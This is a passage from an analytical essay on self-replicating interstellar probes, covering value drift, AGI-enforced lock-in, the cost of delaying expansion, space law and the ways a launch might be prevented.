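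Error correction cannot repair a worn bearing, but it changes one of the model's assumptions. In Kowald's formula, all that the next generation inherits is the quality of the last. A replicator with intact blueprints can also measure each part against the specification and remake the bad ones. Suppose that this removes a share r of the shortfall, multiplied by S because worn machines also inspect badly. Then

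$$S_{n+1} = qS_n + rS_n(1-qS_n), \qquad S^* = \frac{1}{q}\left(1-\frac{1-q}{r}\right)$$

where S* is the level at which quality settles. The threshold from cell biology reappears, because S* is positive only if r is greater than 1 − q. With Kowald's loss of 5 per cent per generation, an r of 0.1 holds quality at 53 per cent, and an r of 0.5 holds it at 95 per cent. The replicator would need a measuring standard that does not wear out, but the wavelengths of light from particular atoms are the same at every star.

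Kowald accepts that a probe could avoid the catastrophe, but argues that nobody would want to build such a probe because greater accuracy means slower copying and a bigger factory. He adds that designers who live for a few centuries, or at most a few millennia, care little about stars their probes will reach 40,000 years from now. This argument is reasonable for explorers with limited resources, but it doesn't apply to a group that wants to keep a galaxy forever, such as Olson's dogmatic launchers. Kowald's only support for the claim that the fastest design lies below the threshold is a sketched curve, so the claim might not hold for a real machine.

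If he is right, a launcher's reach would be limited, but its values would not drift. The factories would follow the original instructions until the last one broke down.

### Two generations or a thousand

Both kinds of decay depend on the number of generations, which a launcher can choose. With the highest fan-out that Armstrong and Sandberg consider, every descendant culture would be at most two steps of colonisation from the original. In Kowald's model, machinery would retain 90 per cent of its original quality after two generations, and building the next probe would take 530 years instead of 500.

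The risk that values will drift also grows with the number of copying steps. If values changed in 1 per cent of steps, 98 per cent of colonies would still have the original values after two steps. If colonists instead crossed a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide in hops of 100 light-years, they would need a thousand steps, and fewer than one line of descent in 20,000 would keep the original values. Keeping 99 per cent of the lines unchanged would require an error rate of 1 in 100,000 per step, compared with 1 in 200 for the two-step plan.

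Selection can also change which values prevail over a long chain of colonies. Hanson predicts that the fastest spreaders will come to dominate the frontier, burning resources as they go, if three conditions hold: colonists' values vary or can change, colonies are free to act on them, and the wave travels far enough for the fastest to pull ahead. Suppose a few colonies drop every aim except expansion and so advance 1 per cent faster than the rest. After 10,000 light-years, their descendants lead by a full hop of 100 light-years and take each new star first. An initially rare change in values can therefore determine what happens to most of a galaxy.

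Digital copying undermines the first condition, since a fleet of exact copies has no variation for selection to work on. High fan-out removes the third. But *Relativistic Colonization*, the forum post that proposed probes that improve on the way, argues that a pattern closer to Hanson's would be more efficient than sending everything directly. Following that advice would make expansion faster but require more generations. Sandberg also notes that his model of long-range settlement is not optimised for speed, and that competition within a species might lead to different strategies.

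Fan-out keeps the number of copying generations low, but it doesn't protect the launcher's values from changes after the last landing. A colony two copying steps from home might last for billions of years, during which its machines would learn, rebuild themselves and perhaps create new minds.

### Whether behaviour would stay true

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that machines could overcome this problem too. An AGI could stay faithful to a goal for a very long time. With enough resources, people could build an institution out of such machines that would pursue the goal until something outside stopped it. If the leading economic and military powers joined in, there might be no outside force strong enough to stop it, and the institution could last for millions or even trillions of years. The paper argues that this kind of lock-in is feasible, but mostly not that it is likely or desirable.

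Forethought describes how this could work on Earth. The rulers write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it and store copies of that AGI in several places. As the working AIs learn and change, somebody periodically reloads the original and asks it whether they still follow the constitution. Nobody has to locate the values within the AGI, because the stored copy preserves the entire mind.

A settled star system would suit such an institution better than Earth does. Defence dominance would protect it from conquest, and it could be founded with no rival parties, foreign neighbours or unwilling citizens. Forethought adds that the rulers could design new inhabitants to approve of the rules, which would make surveillance unnecessary. At technological maturity, no new invention would disrupt the institution.

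The rulers could also secure their control in stages rather than permanently at the outset. Forethought suggests that a government sure of staying in power for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure the next 40. If the periods kept doubling, 27 of them would cover a billion years. With a 1 per cent risk of losing control in each period, the government would have about a 76 per cent chance of lasting that long. If the periods stayed at 10 years with the same risk, it would have only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, and would almost certainly fail within ten thousand.

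Tomasik is much more doubtful. He thinks advanced AI may be a society of interacting parts, like a human economy, with no overall goal written down anywhere. There would then be no definite goal to preserve. Computers also make goals easier to change, so values might drift faster than they did in humans unless great effort went into protecting them. He quotes Hanson's view that designers might store an AI's values redundantly in small, separate parts, but that outside influence and competition would make even these AIs' values drift.

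Self-improvement makes it particularly hard to preserve the launcher's values. Tomasik quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI which rewrites itself a billion times without proving each change correct is bound to go wrong. Even a one-in-a-billion risk at each rewrite would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure. Tomasik suspects that such proofs may be impossible for any system that can learn without limit.

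Reloading the original version helps because each new version is then compared with the first rather than with the one before it. But the original would be judging minds far more capable than itself, acting in a world it had never seen. Someone would have to brief it on the previous million years, and could influence its verdict by what they told it. A launcher could avoid this problem by forbidding its machines to improve themselves, and they would lose little if they were already at technological maturity.

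A reader of *AGI and Lock-in* objected that a reasoning error could lead a civilisation away from its goal even if the goal was stored perfectly and nobody altered it. For example, a civilisation might lock in the aim of producing as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AIs might then find a convincing but wrong argument that a new way of arranging matter would produce twice as much. If all the AIs shared the flaw in reasoning that made the argument convincing, the civilisation would rebuild its worlds accordingly and end up producing something else.

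One author replied that a civilisation could rerun its reasoning under many conditions and have many minds review it. It could also give nearly all its AIs narrow jobs and let none of them do philosophy, though the author thought this a bad idea. The reader answered that a lock-in which wasted 99 per cent of the value would hardly count as a success, and that new technology often raises philosophical questions, so it would be hard to stop philosophical thinking without also stopping technical thinking. This last objection seems the hardest to meet. A colony told to protect human beings, for example, would have to decide whether that included an uploaded mind or a descendant who had rebuilt its own brain, and even an exact copy of its instructions would not contain the answer.

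Two neighbouring colonies with incompatible goals might also agree to share a region and build machines that enforce the treaty on both. Forethought thinks this is possible if each side can inspect the other's AIs. Both colonies would keep their goals, but the first launcher's instructions would no longer determine what happened in that region. Colonies with human-like inhabitants might rebel.

Tomasik also argues from history that it would be surprising if the values of 21st-century humans lasted. Medieval peasants would be appalled by much of modern life, and no creature's values have lasted in billions of years. This is good evidence about values that nobody tries to preserve, but weaker evidence about a launcher who deliberately tries to preserve their own. Much of the drift Tomasik expects would also happen before anybody could build a probe, so the values at risk of becoming permanent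 are the launcher's, which may be strange to people alive today.

A launcher that wanted something simple, such as an untouched galaxy or one filled with copies of a single object, could probably secure it for a very long time. Achieving something as complicated as justice would depend on the machines' judgement, and exact copying does little to make that judgement reliable.

### What a richer payload would weigh

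If complicated values made probes heavier and slower, competition would favour simple values. In 2012 Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, argued that complicated values would not have this effect. He compared two civilisations that start to expand at the same time. One wants to fill the stars with people leading happy lives, and the other wants only to spread.

A civilisation that only wants to expand and one that also wants to care for people afterwards both need probes that can navigate, mine and build. Such probes need an AI, star maps and a huge library of technology. Instructions to start caring for people once the expansion is over might make that library a billionth larger. Since the library is only a small part of the probe, the instructions might slow the probe by a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years, the kinder civilisation would be a hundredth of a light-year behind,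 far less than the difference ordinary luck would make. Cosmic expansion limits how far anyone can go, so the gap would not grow large enough to matter, as it eventually would in an endless universe. The instructions could be even shorter if they only told the probes to obey later orders.

The argument still holds for a much smaller probe carrying much longer instructions. A petabyte about values, stored as densely as DNA, would weigh 9 micrograms and increase the mass of a 30-gram replicator by three ten-millionths. If the launch energy stayed the same, this extra mass would delay a probe travelling at 0.99c by about five years over a billion light-years. The launcher could avoid the delay by using less than a millionth more energy.

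A civilisation with richer aims would have to expand as single-mindedly as its rival and turn to those aims only when speed no longer mattered. People find such patience difficult, but a launcher could program it into the probes. The probes might also have to keep devoting resources to defence after the race was over, and Shulman's comparison does not establish how much that would leave for anything else.

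A launcher therefore doesn't have to give its probes crude goals to make them fly fast. It might have to if it rushes the launch, because working out what a good future requires takes much longer than storing the answer. A group that feared its rivals were about to launch could be tempted to send whatever goals it already had.

### Three kinds of payload

Sending machines with a fixed goal is the only way for a launcher to fully determine which values persist, and the effects depend entirely on the goal. Probes that take pictures and then stop would barely affect anyone else, but probes that turn every planet into monuments would deprive everyone else of the galaxy. If the launcher installed the goal badly, the machines at the destination would have no reason to correct it.

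The launcher could instead send a human-like society, of biological or simulated people, and leave them free to change their minds. Its doctrine might then disappear within a few centuries, as many doctrines have on Earth. But the settlers could also choose to stop changing. Forethought expects that people will one day be able to edit their own beliefs, and that a zealot might choose to become incapable of doubt. The launcher could rule out some outcomes by adding a nightwatchman, an AI that enforces a few universal rules and otherwise leaves the settlers alone.

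A third payload would consist of machines or people who claim the stars, use as little as possible and keep deliberating about what to do with the rest. Forethought imagines probes that build an array of radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions, so some of the deliberation could happen at home. This payload is the hardest to install because the launcher has to specify who takes part, what counts as a good argument and when the discussion ends, and an error in any of these could spoil the result without anybody noticing. Forethought also warns that a dictator would never have to hear an opposing view, and the same could be true of deliberators who all came from one sect or company.

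With each of these payloads, the launcher chooses who gets to decide. If it fixes a goal, it makes the decision itself. If it sends a society, the settlers and their descendants decide, and if it sends deliberators, a body it selected decides. Even if the launcher orders the payload to wait for instructions from humanity, it still chooses who speaks for humanity. After a million years, the deliberators might conclude that the launch was wrong and offer the stars to everyone it had excluded, but nobody outside the payload could make them do so.

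## What collective reflection would lose, and what waiting costs

After a launch, the people who stay at home can still deliberate about what the future should be like, and then launch probes of their own. But they lose a share of the reachable universe and the chance to set rules that hold everywhere in it. Premise 6 is that this loss matters. The size of the loss varies by a factor of billions from one launch to another.

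### One galaxy, or four billion

Probes travelling at 0.99c could reach about 4.13 billion galaxies. If a group sends probes to one distant galaxy, with instructions to settle it and go no further, it takes one part in 4.13 billion of what humanity could have reached. Cosmic expansion puts about the same share out of reach every year or so. By this measure, humanity would lose more by finishing its deliberations two years late than by losing that galaxy to the group.

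The instruction to go no further makes all the difference. Without it, the replicators could build launchers in their new galaxy and send copies to others. Let χ<sub>1</sub> be the distance to the rival's first stop, and let humanity launch d years after the rival did, with both sides travelling at close to the speed of light. For a much more distant galaxy at an angle θ from that first stop, as seen from Earth, the route through the stop is longer than the direct one by χ<sub>1</sub>(1 − cos θ) light-years. The rival arrives first wherever this detour is shorter than d, which is true over the following share of the sky:

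$$\text{share} = \frac{d}{2\chi_1} \qquad (d \le 2\chi_1)$$

If the first stop is Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away, the rival gains one five-millionth of the distant galaxies for every year humanity waits. After 5 million years, it can reach all of them first. If the first stop is Alpha Centauri, it can do so after nine years. (These delays should exclude the time the replicators need to build their launchers.) A single probe can therefore deprive everyone else of almost nothing or almost everything, depending on instructions only the launcher has seen.

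Launching probes to every galaxy in range would claim nearly all the reachable stars at once. If the launcher left the Milky Way alone, people at home would still have about 250 billion stars, or 25 for each of ten billion people. That is far more than humanity has ever used, but only about a four-billionth of what it might have had. Unless the first probes travelled close to the maximum speed, later, faster ones could also overtake them and reach many of the distant galaxies first.

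Groups with different values could divide up galaxies more easily than they could divide up rules meant for everyone. If humanity decided that nobody anywhere should create minds in order to make them suffer, the settlers of a single galaxy who ignored the rule could break it around billions of stars. Sandberg warned that such rules have to be in place before people lose contact.

Humanity could try to negotiate with whoever had already settled a galaxy. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculated how many messages a new colony and the home galaxy can exchange before expansion separates them. For a galaxy at distance χ that probes reach at an average speed v, given as a fraction of c, the number is

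$$n = \frac{\chi_h}{\chi} - \frac{1}{v}$$

where χ<sub>h</sub> is the horizon distance, which Olson puts at 16.6 billion light-years. With NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside our own group, the two sides could exchange about 2,770 messages, each taking at least six million years to arrive. With the Perseus–Pisces supercluster they could exchange about 70. If the settlers spread at 0.26c, half of the galaxies they finally occupy could never send home even one. So there would be time for a treaty with the nearer galaxies, but only if their occupants were willing to listen. Had humanity settled those galaxies itself, it could have sent the rules along with the settlers.

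### What expansion takes each year

If nobody else is going to launch, waiting is remarkably cheap. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, starts from the cosmic event horizon, which he puts at 16.5 billion light-years. Over the next year this distance will shrink by about one light-year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share lost is

$$\frac{\Delta V}{V} \approx \frac{3 \times 1}{16.5 \times 10^9} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-10}$$

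which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. With roughly 20 billion galaxies inside the limit, about three a year go out of reach.

In 2013 Armstrong estimated the loss at slightly more than one galaxy a year. This differs from Ord's figure because *Eternity in six hours* counts only bright galaxies and assumes coasting probes, which gives a total of 4.13 billion reachable galaxies, compared with Ord's 20 billion. In both estimates, a delay of a million years loses about 0.02 per cent of the total.

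| Delay | Galaxies lost to expansion | Distant galaxies lost to a rival spreading from Andromeda |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% | 0.02% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 20% |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | all |
| 100 million years | 2% | all |
| 1 billion years | 20% | all |

The middle column follows Ord, who finds nearly the same percentages for any speed between 2 and 100 per cent of c. A probe's range is proportional to its sustained speed, so a delay reduces the range of slow and fast probes by the same proportion. In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that only this relative loss matters, and that it gives humanity no reason for haste. A year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success, or the quality of what people eventually do in each galaxy, by one part in 5 billion.

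Waiting looks much worse in absolute numbers. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost while the local supercluster remains unsettled. It assumes 10<sup>13</sup> stars, each able to power 10<sup>42</sup> computer operations a second, and 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second to simulate one human mind. That comes to 10<sup>38</sup> lives lost for every century of delay, or about 10<sup>29</sup> every second. If only biological humans count, at ten billion per star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

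Bostrom thought the chance of settling the stars at all mattered far more than the date, because galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone can now influence last for years or decades. He estimated that cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. Ord's figures would justify a longer delay, since the expansion of the universe takes about 50 million years to put 1 per cent of the galaxies out of reach. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, the phrase "astronomical waste" is now usually used to mean the value lost through failed or flawed expansion into space. A hurried launch with bad values would avoid the loss from delay that Bostrom meant by the phrase, but it would be a clear case of flawed expansion.

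Stars also burn their fuel while humanity waits. If settlers could use only starlight, a million years of delay would waste about 0.01 per cent of what a star like the sun emits over its lifetime. They could probably get more energy by using black holes. Ord notes that stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole through the disc around it can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. Someone who mainly wants to run computers might even gain by waiting, because erasing a bit takes less energy when the surroundings are colder. In 500 billion years the background radiation will be a trillionth as warm as it is now, though other physicists have questioned how useful that would be.

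None of these figures includes the risk of extinction while waiting, which is probably the greatest drawback of delay. If humanity had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying itself in any given year, the expected loss would be 5,000 times the loss from the expansion of the universe. Ord's own plan avoids most of this problem by making humanity safe before the reflection begins. Settling the solar system might provide some of that safety without sending anything to other stars. But if the reflection began while humanity was still in serious danger, the expected loss would be much larger than the table shows.

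Some galaxies are about to go out of reach and can be reached only if probes launch now. In an online discussion, one commenter imagined that the ancient Greeks could have sent a self-replicating probe to such a galaxy, and preferred a galaxy full of ancient Greek morality to none at all. But such a galaxy might not be better than an empty one, because the Greeks kept slaves and a galaxy with their morality could contain a great many. The argument also applies to only about three of the 20 billion galaxies in any one year.

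### When engineers finish before philosophers

Rivals change how much a group loses by waiting, as the last column of the table shows. In another online exchange, one participant pointed out that slightly faster probes launched a few years later can beat rushed ones. Another agreed that this makes it unclear how a race would make any outcome permanent, but guessed that people will learn to build probes that travel just below the speed of light before they learn what to do with the universe. Once such probes exist, a group in a race loses by waiting, so it launches with whatever values it has. It will probably also have put most of its computing power into winning, leaving little for working out what the probes should do when they arrive.

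The guess is plausible. Engineers can measure their progress towards a limit set by physics, but philosophers have argued about the good life for some 2,500 years without agreeing on what would count as finishing. AI could speed up both kinds of work, but the participant who made the guess doubted it would speed them up equally, since a system might be better than people at almost everything and still reason badly about values.

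Until engineers reach that limit, the chance of overtaking a rushed launch gives a cautious group some time. Afterwards it gives none.

Even then, a small share may be enough. Suppose that a rushed launch would win a share S of the galaxies, with values that achieve only a fraction q of what the group would want after reflection. Waiting would leave it a smaller share s, which it would use well. Waiting is better if

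$$s > qS$$

If rushed values achieve half of what is possible, waiting is worthwhile only if the group keeps at least half of the share it could have won. But if good outcomes are a very narrow target and rushed values achieve only a billionth of what is possible, about four galaxies used well are worth as much as all 4.13 billion used badly. The participant who expected engineers to finish first allowed for this possibility, writing that a single probe with considered values might be worth more than a trillion without them.

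The inequality doesn't account for what rivals do with the rest. If they fill it with suffering, four good galaxies would do little to make up for that. Reflection could also miss a very narrow target. And it isn't obvious how the patient group would get even its small share, because a rival that had sent probes everywhere at top speed would arrive first everywhere. On the dust figures in *Eternity in six hours*, a rival sending 40 probes per galaxy would miss roughly one galaxy in ten, but copies of its probes would soon reach the galaxies it missed. For a target ten billion light-years away, another galaxy is usually so close to the direct line that stopping there adds only a decade or two, plus the time to build a launcher. The patient group would have to rely on rivals who didn't want everything, or on an agreement.

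In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways competition can go wrong. It can leave everybody worse off, as when racing settlers burn the resources they are racing for, which gives everybody a reason to sign an agreement. Good values can also be a handicap in themselves, so that whoever lacks them gains from having no agreement. In a comment on the talk, a reader applies the second problem to space probes, suggesting that a race might disadvantage people who want to reflect and make it harder to put safeguards in place everywhere.

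Working out complicated values takes time, and in a race, those who take that time may fall behind. Shulman's point that such values add almost nothing to a probe's mass does not solve this problem, because it applies only once somebody has worked them out.

The same reader was fairly relaxed about competition with "locusts", Carlsmith's name for value systems whose only aim is to grow and consume. The reader thought it about 80 per cent likely that defence would dominate attack, so leaving the locusts unconstrained might lose around 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. But because defence dominance protects whoever arrives first, it would make a hasty launch harder to undo as well as making conquest by locusts less likely.

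### Many colonies and one disaster

Even well-meaning settlers might endanger everyone else. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that some disasters could destroy a civilisation of any size, and that a galaxy of independent colonies would almost certainly cause one eventually. As in the unilateralist's curse, the risk grows with the number of independent actors, but here it also grows over time because every colony gets a new chance each year to cause a disaster.

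If each of 100 million star systems has a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of starting such a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent within 10,000 years and more than 99.99 per cent within 100,000. A single system with the same yearly risk would take a trillion years to reach 63 per cent.

Stone's list of possible disasters includes self-replicating weapons and hostile superintelligence. The hardest to defend against is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its way. Stone puts the chance that physics allows it at 50 per cent. He makes clear that his estimates are personal guesses, and he suspects that the list is missing more than half of the real dangers.

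"Inevitable" is too strong, though. If physics rules a disaster out, its yearly chance is zero however many colonies there are. The chance could also fall as colonies learn. If it halved every thousand years in the example, the total risk over all future time would be only about 13 per cent. Cosmic expansion also limits how far a disaster can spread. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years each group of galaxies will be alone, so a disaster in one could not reach the others. Even today, a collapse that began when probes arrived in a galaxy more than half the horizon distance away could never reach us, for the same reason that a message could not.

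If Stone is even partly right, counting galaxies underestimates what would be lost in a launch. The sect that wanted one galaxy would still hold only a four-billionth of the total, but if that galaxy were fairly near, an experiment there could destroy the Milky Way. The main loss would then be common rules. Losing them would also be a problem for anyone who hopes reflection will end with many groups settling the stars in their own ways.

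Stone thinks a system of government would have to travel with the settlers or ahead of them, know every way disaster could happen, and have the power to prevent each one. He compares this to creating God and admits it has "very authoritarian vibes". He recommends a long reflection before anyone leaves. He thinks the first interstellar mission might not be final, because one launched in the next few decades would be slow enough for later ships to catch up with it and invite its settlers to join.

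### The case against a long reflection

So far, reflection has appeared as something that a launch might interrupt. It could also fail without any help from a launch.

Collective reflection might never converge. People who have heard every argument may still want different things, because they began with different values and no fact can settle the matter. Reflection could then produce a compromise instead of agreement. For example, dividing 20 billion galaxies among ten billion people would give each person two. That would satisfy people whose aims mainly require resources, but not those who object to what others plan to do with their share, and reflection would most need to resolve disagreements of that kind.

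Reflection might also go on too long. When a year's delay loses only one part in 5 billion of the galaxies we could reach, almost any hope of a better answer justifies another year. Suppose that reflection can improve the future by half of its greatest possible value, and that each thousand years brings half of the remaining improvement. If the only loss is from cosmic expansion, waiting another year remains worthwhile for about 21,000 years. A one-in-a-million yearly risk of extinction shortens this to about 8,400 years, and a risk of one in 10,000 shortens it to about 2,000. Real deliberation would not progress so smoothly, but the example shows that how long to wait should depend far more on the danger of waiting than on the loss of galaxies.

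Stagnation is a subtler danger. People have often changed their moral views after seeing others live differently, and a society that forbids irreversible steps may also forbid many experiments it could learn from. Defenders of a ban can reply that one solar system has room for many kinds of society. That reply is good if the ban covers only launches to other stars, but weaker if enforcing it means supervising every factory that could build a replicator.

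The people who supervise the factories may become the most serious problem. Somebody has to run the reflection and decide when it is finished. They would lose that power when it ended, so they would have a reason to prolong it. Reflection meant to keep options open could then cause the lock-in it was supposed to prevent. A launch can at least leave people at home free to disagree with it, while a permanent committee might not allow dissent.

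It is also unclear whether anyone in power would choose to reflect. One participant in the online exchange expected that leaders who suddenly had to decide the future of the universe would think about it carefully by ordinary standards, but far less carefully than the stakes deserved. If so, there would be no long reflection for a launch to interrupt. Humanity would lose only some decades of ordinary politics, during which people might or might not have come to see the question differently, and this would be a smaller loss than that of a long reflection.

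### If distant galaxies matter little

Most people have never thought about the reachable universe, and many would not change their plans for it. The argument from astronomical waste applies most directly to people who think that an additional happy life adds the same value however many there already are and whenever it is lived. Bostrom says that both conditions can be relaxed somewhat. The condition about time can be relaxed only very slightly. If a good loses a millionth of its value for each year it lies in the future, a settlement on the far side of the Milky Way keeps about 90 per cent of its value, one in Andromeda keeps 8 per cent, and one in a galaxy a billion light-years away keeps practically none.

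Someone who applied that discount would care about the Milky Way and little else. The expansion of the universe would never carry anything they cared much about out of reach, because gravity holds the Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies of its group together. A rival's launch to four billion distant galaxies would hardly trouble them, but a launch to the nearest few thousand stars could, even though those stars are a minuscule share of the universe.

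Other people care mainly about those who are already alive or who will exist anyway. For them, Bostrom argues, extinction would be a disaster because it would cut short billions of lives, but not because it would prevent later ones. He adds that if there is even a 1 per cent chance that people now living could survive to enjoy the resources of the stars, those who hold this view have a reason to want speed as well as safety. A thousand-year reflection would not help anyone who died in its first century. But people alive now most need longer lives, which medicine can provide without space probes. Bostrom also notes that extra wealth does little for people who already have plenty, so a second galaxy might add very little to a long life.

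Some distant matter is useful even to people who care only about what happens at home. But Olson shows that if the probes are fast, seven-eighths of the galaxies they reach can never send anything back, and so are worth nothing to those people. He still thinks these galaxies may be the most important part of humanity's legacy. He compares their inhabitants to great-great-grandchildren, who we hope will do well even though we will never meet them.

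## Ways to prevent or constrain a launch, and their own risks

Premise 2 is that the rest of humanity cannot stop a minority from launching. Whether this is true depends partly on what governments are legally allowed to inspect and forbid. Those powers come mainly from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 states have joined, including every major spacefaring country.

### What the law requires now

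Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for whatever its companies and citizens do in space. Private missions need "authorization and continuing supervision" from a government, so a company cannot lawfully launch a probe that no state has approved. But no government can supervise a self-replicating probe four light-years away. A strict reading might therefore bar a state from approving any craft it will be unable to supervise. No court has tested that reading, and states have already launched craft, such as the Voyagers, that will keep travelling after they lose contact with Earth.

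Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it. The article also protects ownership of objects "constructed on a celestial body", so a launcher could argue that it owned its factory and every copy. It is less clear whether the state would keep jurisdiction over the copies, because a copy built at another star was never launched from Earth and is not on any register.

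Owning machines on a celestial body does not mean owning the ground under them, and Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids "national appropriation" of celestial bodies. But Salter (2026), in *How do we settle the final frontier?*, suggests that private settlements may be easier to reconcile with international law than public ones. If so, a sect could fill a galaxy with its machines, keep everyone else out in practice, and argue that this was not national appropriation.

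Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty comes closest to protecting everyone else. It requires states to act "with due regard to the corresponding interests" of the other parties and to avoid harmful contamination of celestial bodies. A state that expects a mission to interfere with other states' activities must consult them first, but they cannot veto the mission, and no state has activities in Andromeda for a probe to interfere with. The contamination rule has mostly concerned microbes, and *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* finds that current regulation is inadequate even for that risk.

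Compensation would not help much either. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024) counts the 1972 Liability Convention among the foundations for regulating AI in space. The convention covers death, injury and damage to property, but not the loss of a chance to settle a galaxy that nobody owns.

None of the five United Nations space treaties mentions self-replicating machines or travel to other stars. The Moon Agreement of 1979, the most restrictive of them, applies only within the solar system and has fewer than 20 parties. Any state can leave the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice.

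National licences implement Article VI. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration reviews payloads and can refuse one that would endanger public safety, national security, foreign policy interests or the country's treaty obligations. An official could refuse a replicator on those grounds, but the criteria do not mention replicators. American law also defines a launch as putting something into space "from Earth", so a probe built and fired by a factory on Mercury would need no launch licence. In August 2025 an executive order directed the Commerce Department to propose a way to authorise novel space activities that existing rules did not clearly cover.

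One country's regulator can also decide for everyone. *The ESO is Deeply Concerned About Space Data Centers* (Gough, 2026) reports that the United States has approved SpaceX's plan for another million satellites, to the dismay of the European Southern Observatory. A White House proclamation of 3 November 2026, which Salter quotes, declares the solar system open to "the establishment of a permanent presence by American citizens".

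Diplomats have more immediate problems than interstellar probes. The world still has no system for managing traffic in orbit, according to Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026), and Bharadwaj and Azcárate Ortega's *AI in Outer Space* (2026) describes a governance gap for AI in space. Euronews' *International Space Forum in Rome gathers 45 countries* (2026) reports on a November meeting about future space rules. A ban on replicators could at least build on existing treaties, which make states responsible for private launches.

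### Inspecting space industry

A moratorium would ban sending replicators out of the solar system until some agreed date or decision. Inspectors would enforce it by visiting the places where someone could build or launch one. They might begin by requiring every space facility above a certain power level to register and admit inspectors.

How well an energy limit works depends on the weight of the replicator. If the limit were one gigawatt, the output of a large power station, a group that stayed just below it would need about 200 years to collect the energy for a single antimatter probe at 0.99c, and more than 47,000 years for a 500-tonne replicator going to a nearby star at 0.1c.

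A 30-gram replicator making the same slow journey is a different matter. With the fusion engine described earlier, its mass at launch would be about 100 grams, and

$$E = \frac{(\gamma-1)\,mc^2}{0.5} \approx \frac{0.005 \times 0.1 \times 9\times10^{16}}{0.5} \approx 9 \times 10^{13}\ \text{J}$$

which a one-gigawatt station produces in about a day. Nobody knows how to make a fusion engine that small. If somebody did, inspectors could learn nothing from power supplies and would have to look for the replicator itself, which could be in any well-equipped workshop.

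Inspection works best against slow projects. The collectors on Mercury for 40 antimatter probes would take about ten years to grow from the first square kilometre. If inspectors had a 30 per cent chance of noticing each year, they would have a 97 per cent chance over the decade. But a group that already ran a large, lawful space industry might need only a month to repurpose it, which would give the same inspectors a 3 per cent chance of noticing in time. Stone's *3 stages of competition for the long term future* lists this route among the ways to win the solar system, with a nation building up slowly using the equipment it already has in space until it has enough to pull ahead.

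As long as replicators could not make their own chips, inspectors could also monitor chip shipments. A factory that depended on Earth for chips could grow only as fast as they arrived, so controlling the shipments would limit its growth. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a commentary on a scenario discussed below, describes how the United States and China could trace existing AI chips through the makers' sales records, and estimates that they would find 98.5 per cent. Sales records would stop being useful once a machine in the asteroid belt could make its own chips.

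The political obstacles may be greater than the technical ones. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that serious delays sometimes require more agreement between countries than is feasible, because companies want the profits of a growing industry and governments fear that an adversary will dominate space. In the scenario in *Introducing Plan A*, rivals deal with a similar fear by confining their fastest industrial growth to special zones that they all monitor. Applying this to space would give the inspectors detailed knowledge of everyone's industry and the power to halt it, and they could use that power to hold back a commercial rival as easily as to prevent a launch.

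### Closing the way off Earth

A cruder method is to stop unapproved rockets from leaving Earth, which the United States may soon be able to try. It could have about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once SpaceX's Starship is flying, and Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) considers whether it might lock its rivals out. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking US satellites, blinding them with lasers or striking US launch sites. Separately, Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to break nuclear deterrence through dominance in space, but to refrain from using it.

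In September 2026, the Air Force secretary confirmed that the United States keeps weapons in orbit, according to *The tragedy of the orbital commons* (Salter, 2026).

A weaker power could try to block everyone with debris. In 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites at an altitude of 485 km and scattered more than 1,500 trackable fragments. Closing space takes vastly more than that, because a departing rocket is among the debris for only a few minutes. For a rocket with a frontal area A that climbs at speed w through fragments moving at speed u relative to it, the number of fragments that gives an even chance of a hit is

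$$N = \frac{4\pi r^2\,w\,\ln 2}{A\,u}$$

where r is the distance of the debris from the centre of the Earth. With a frontal area of 10 square metres, a climb of 2 km a second, a relative speed of 10 km a second and debris about 700 km up, N is nearly nine trillion. At one gram each, the fragments would weigh about nine million tonnes, as much as an asteroid some 200 metres across. The European Space Agency estimates that about 1.2 million pieces larger than a centimetre are in orbit now.

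Satellites are much easier to destroy this way than rockets because they stay in orbit. If the debris filled a layer 600 km thick, a hundred-thousandth of that amount would give a satellite of the same size an even chance of being hit within a year, while a passing rocket would face odds of about 1 in 140,000. A group that used debris to prevent interstellar launches would therefore wreck the satellites that inspectors depend on long before it stopped a probe. The debris also wouldn't affect a factory already on an asteroid.

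Whoever blocks launches also gains control over all other uses of space, including weather forecasting, navigation and early warning of nuclear attack. Other states would probably treat the blockade as an act of war.

### Olson's thousand-year ban

Olson thinks no ban is good enough, because even if humanity observed one for 1,000 years, a single launch after that would still spread probes. He concludes that people who want the universe left alone have to expand too, and get their own probes to the galaxies first to keep everybody else out.

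For a permanent ban, the first half of this is hard to dispute. If a ban has a chance h of lapsing in any year, its chance of lasting T years is

$$P = (1-h)^T \approx e^{-hT}$$

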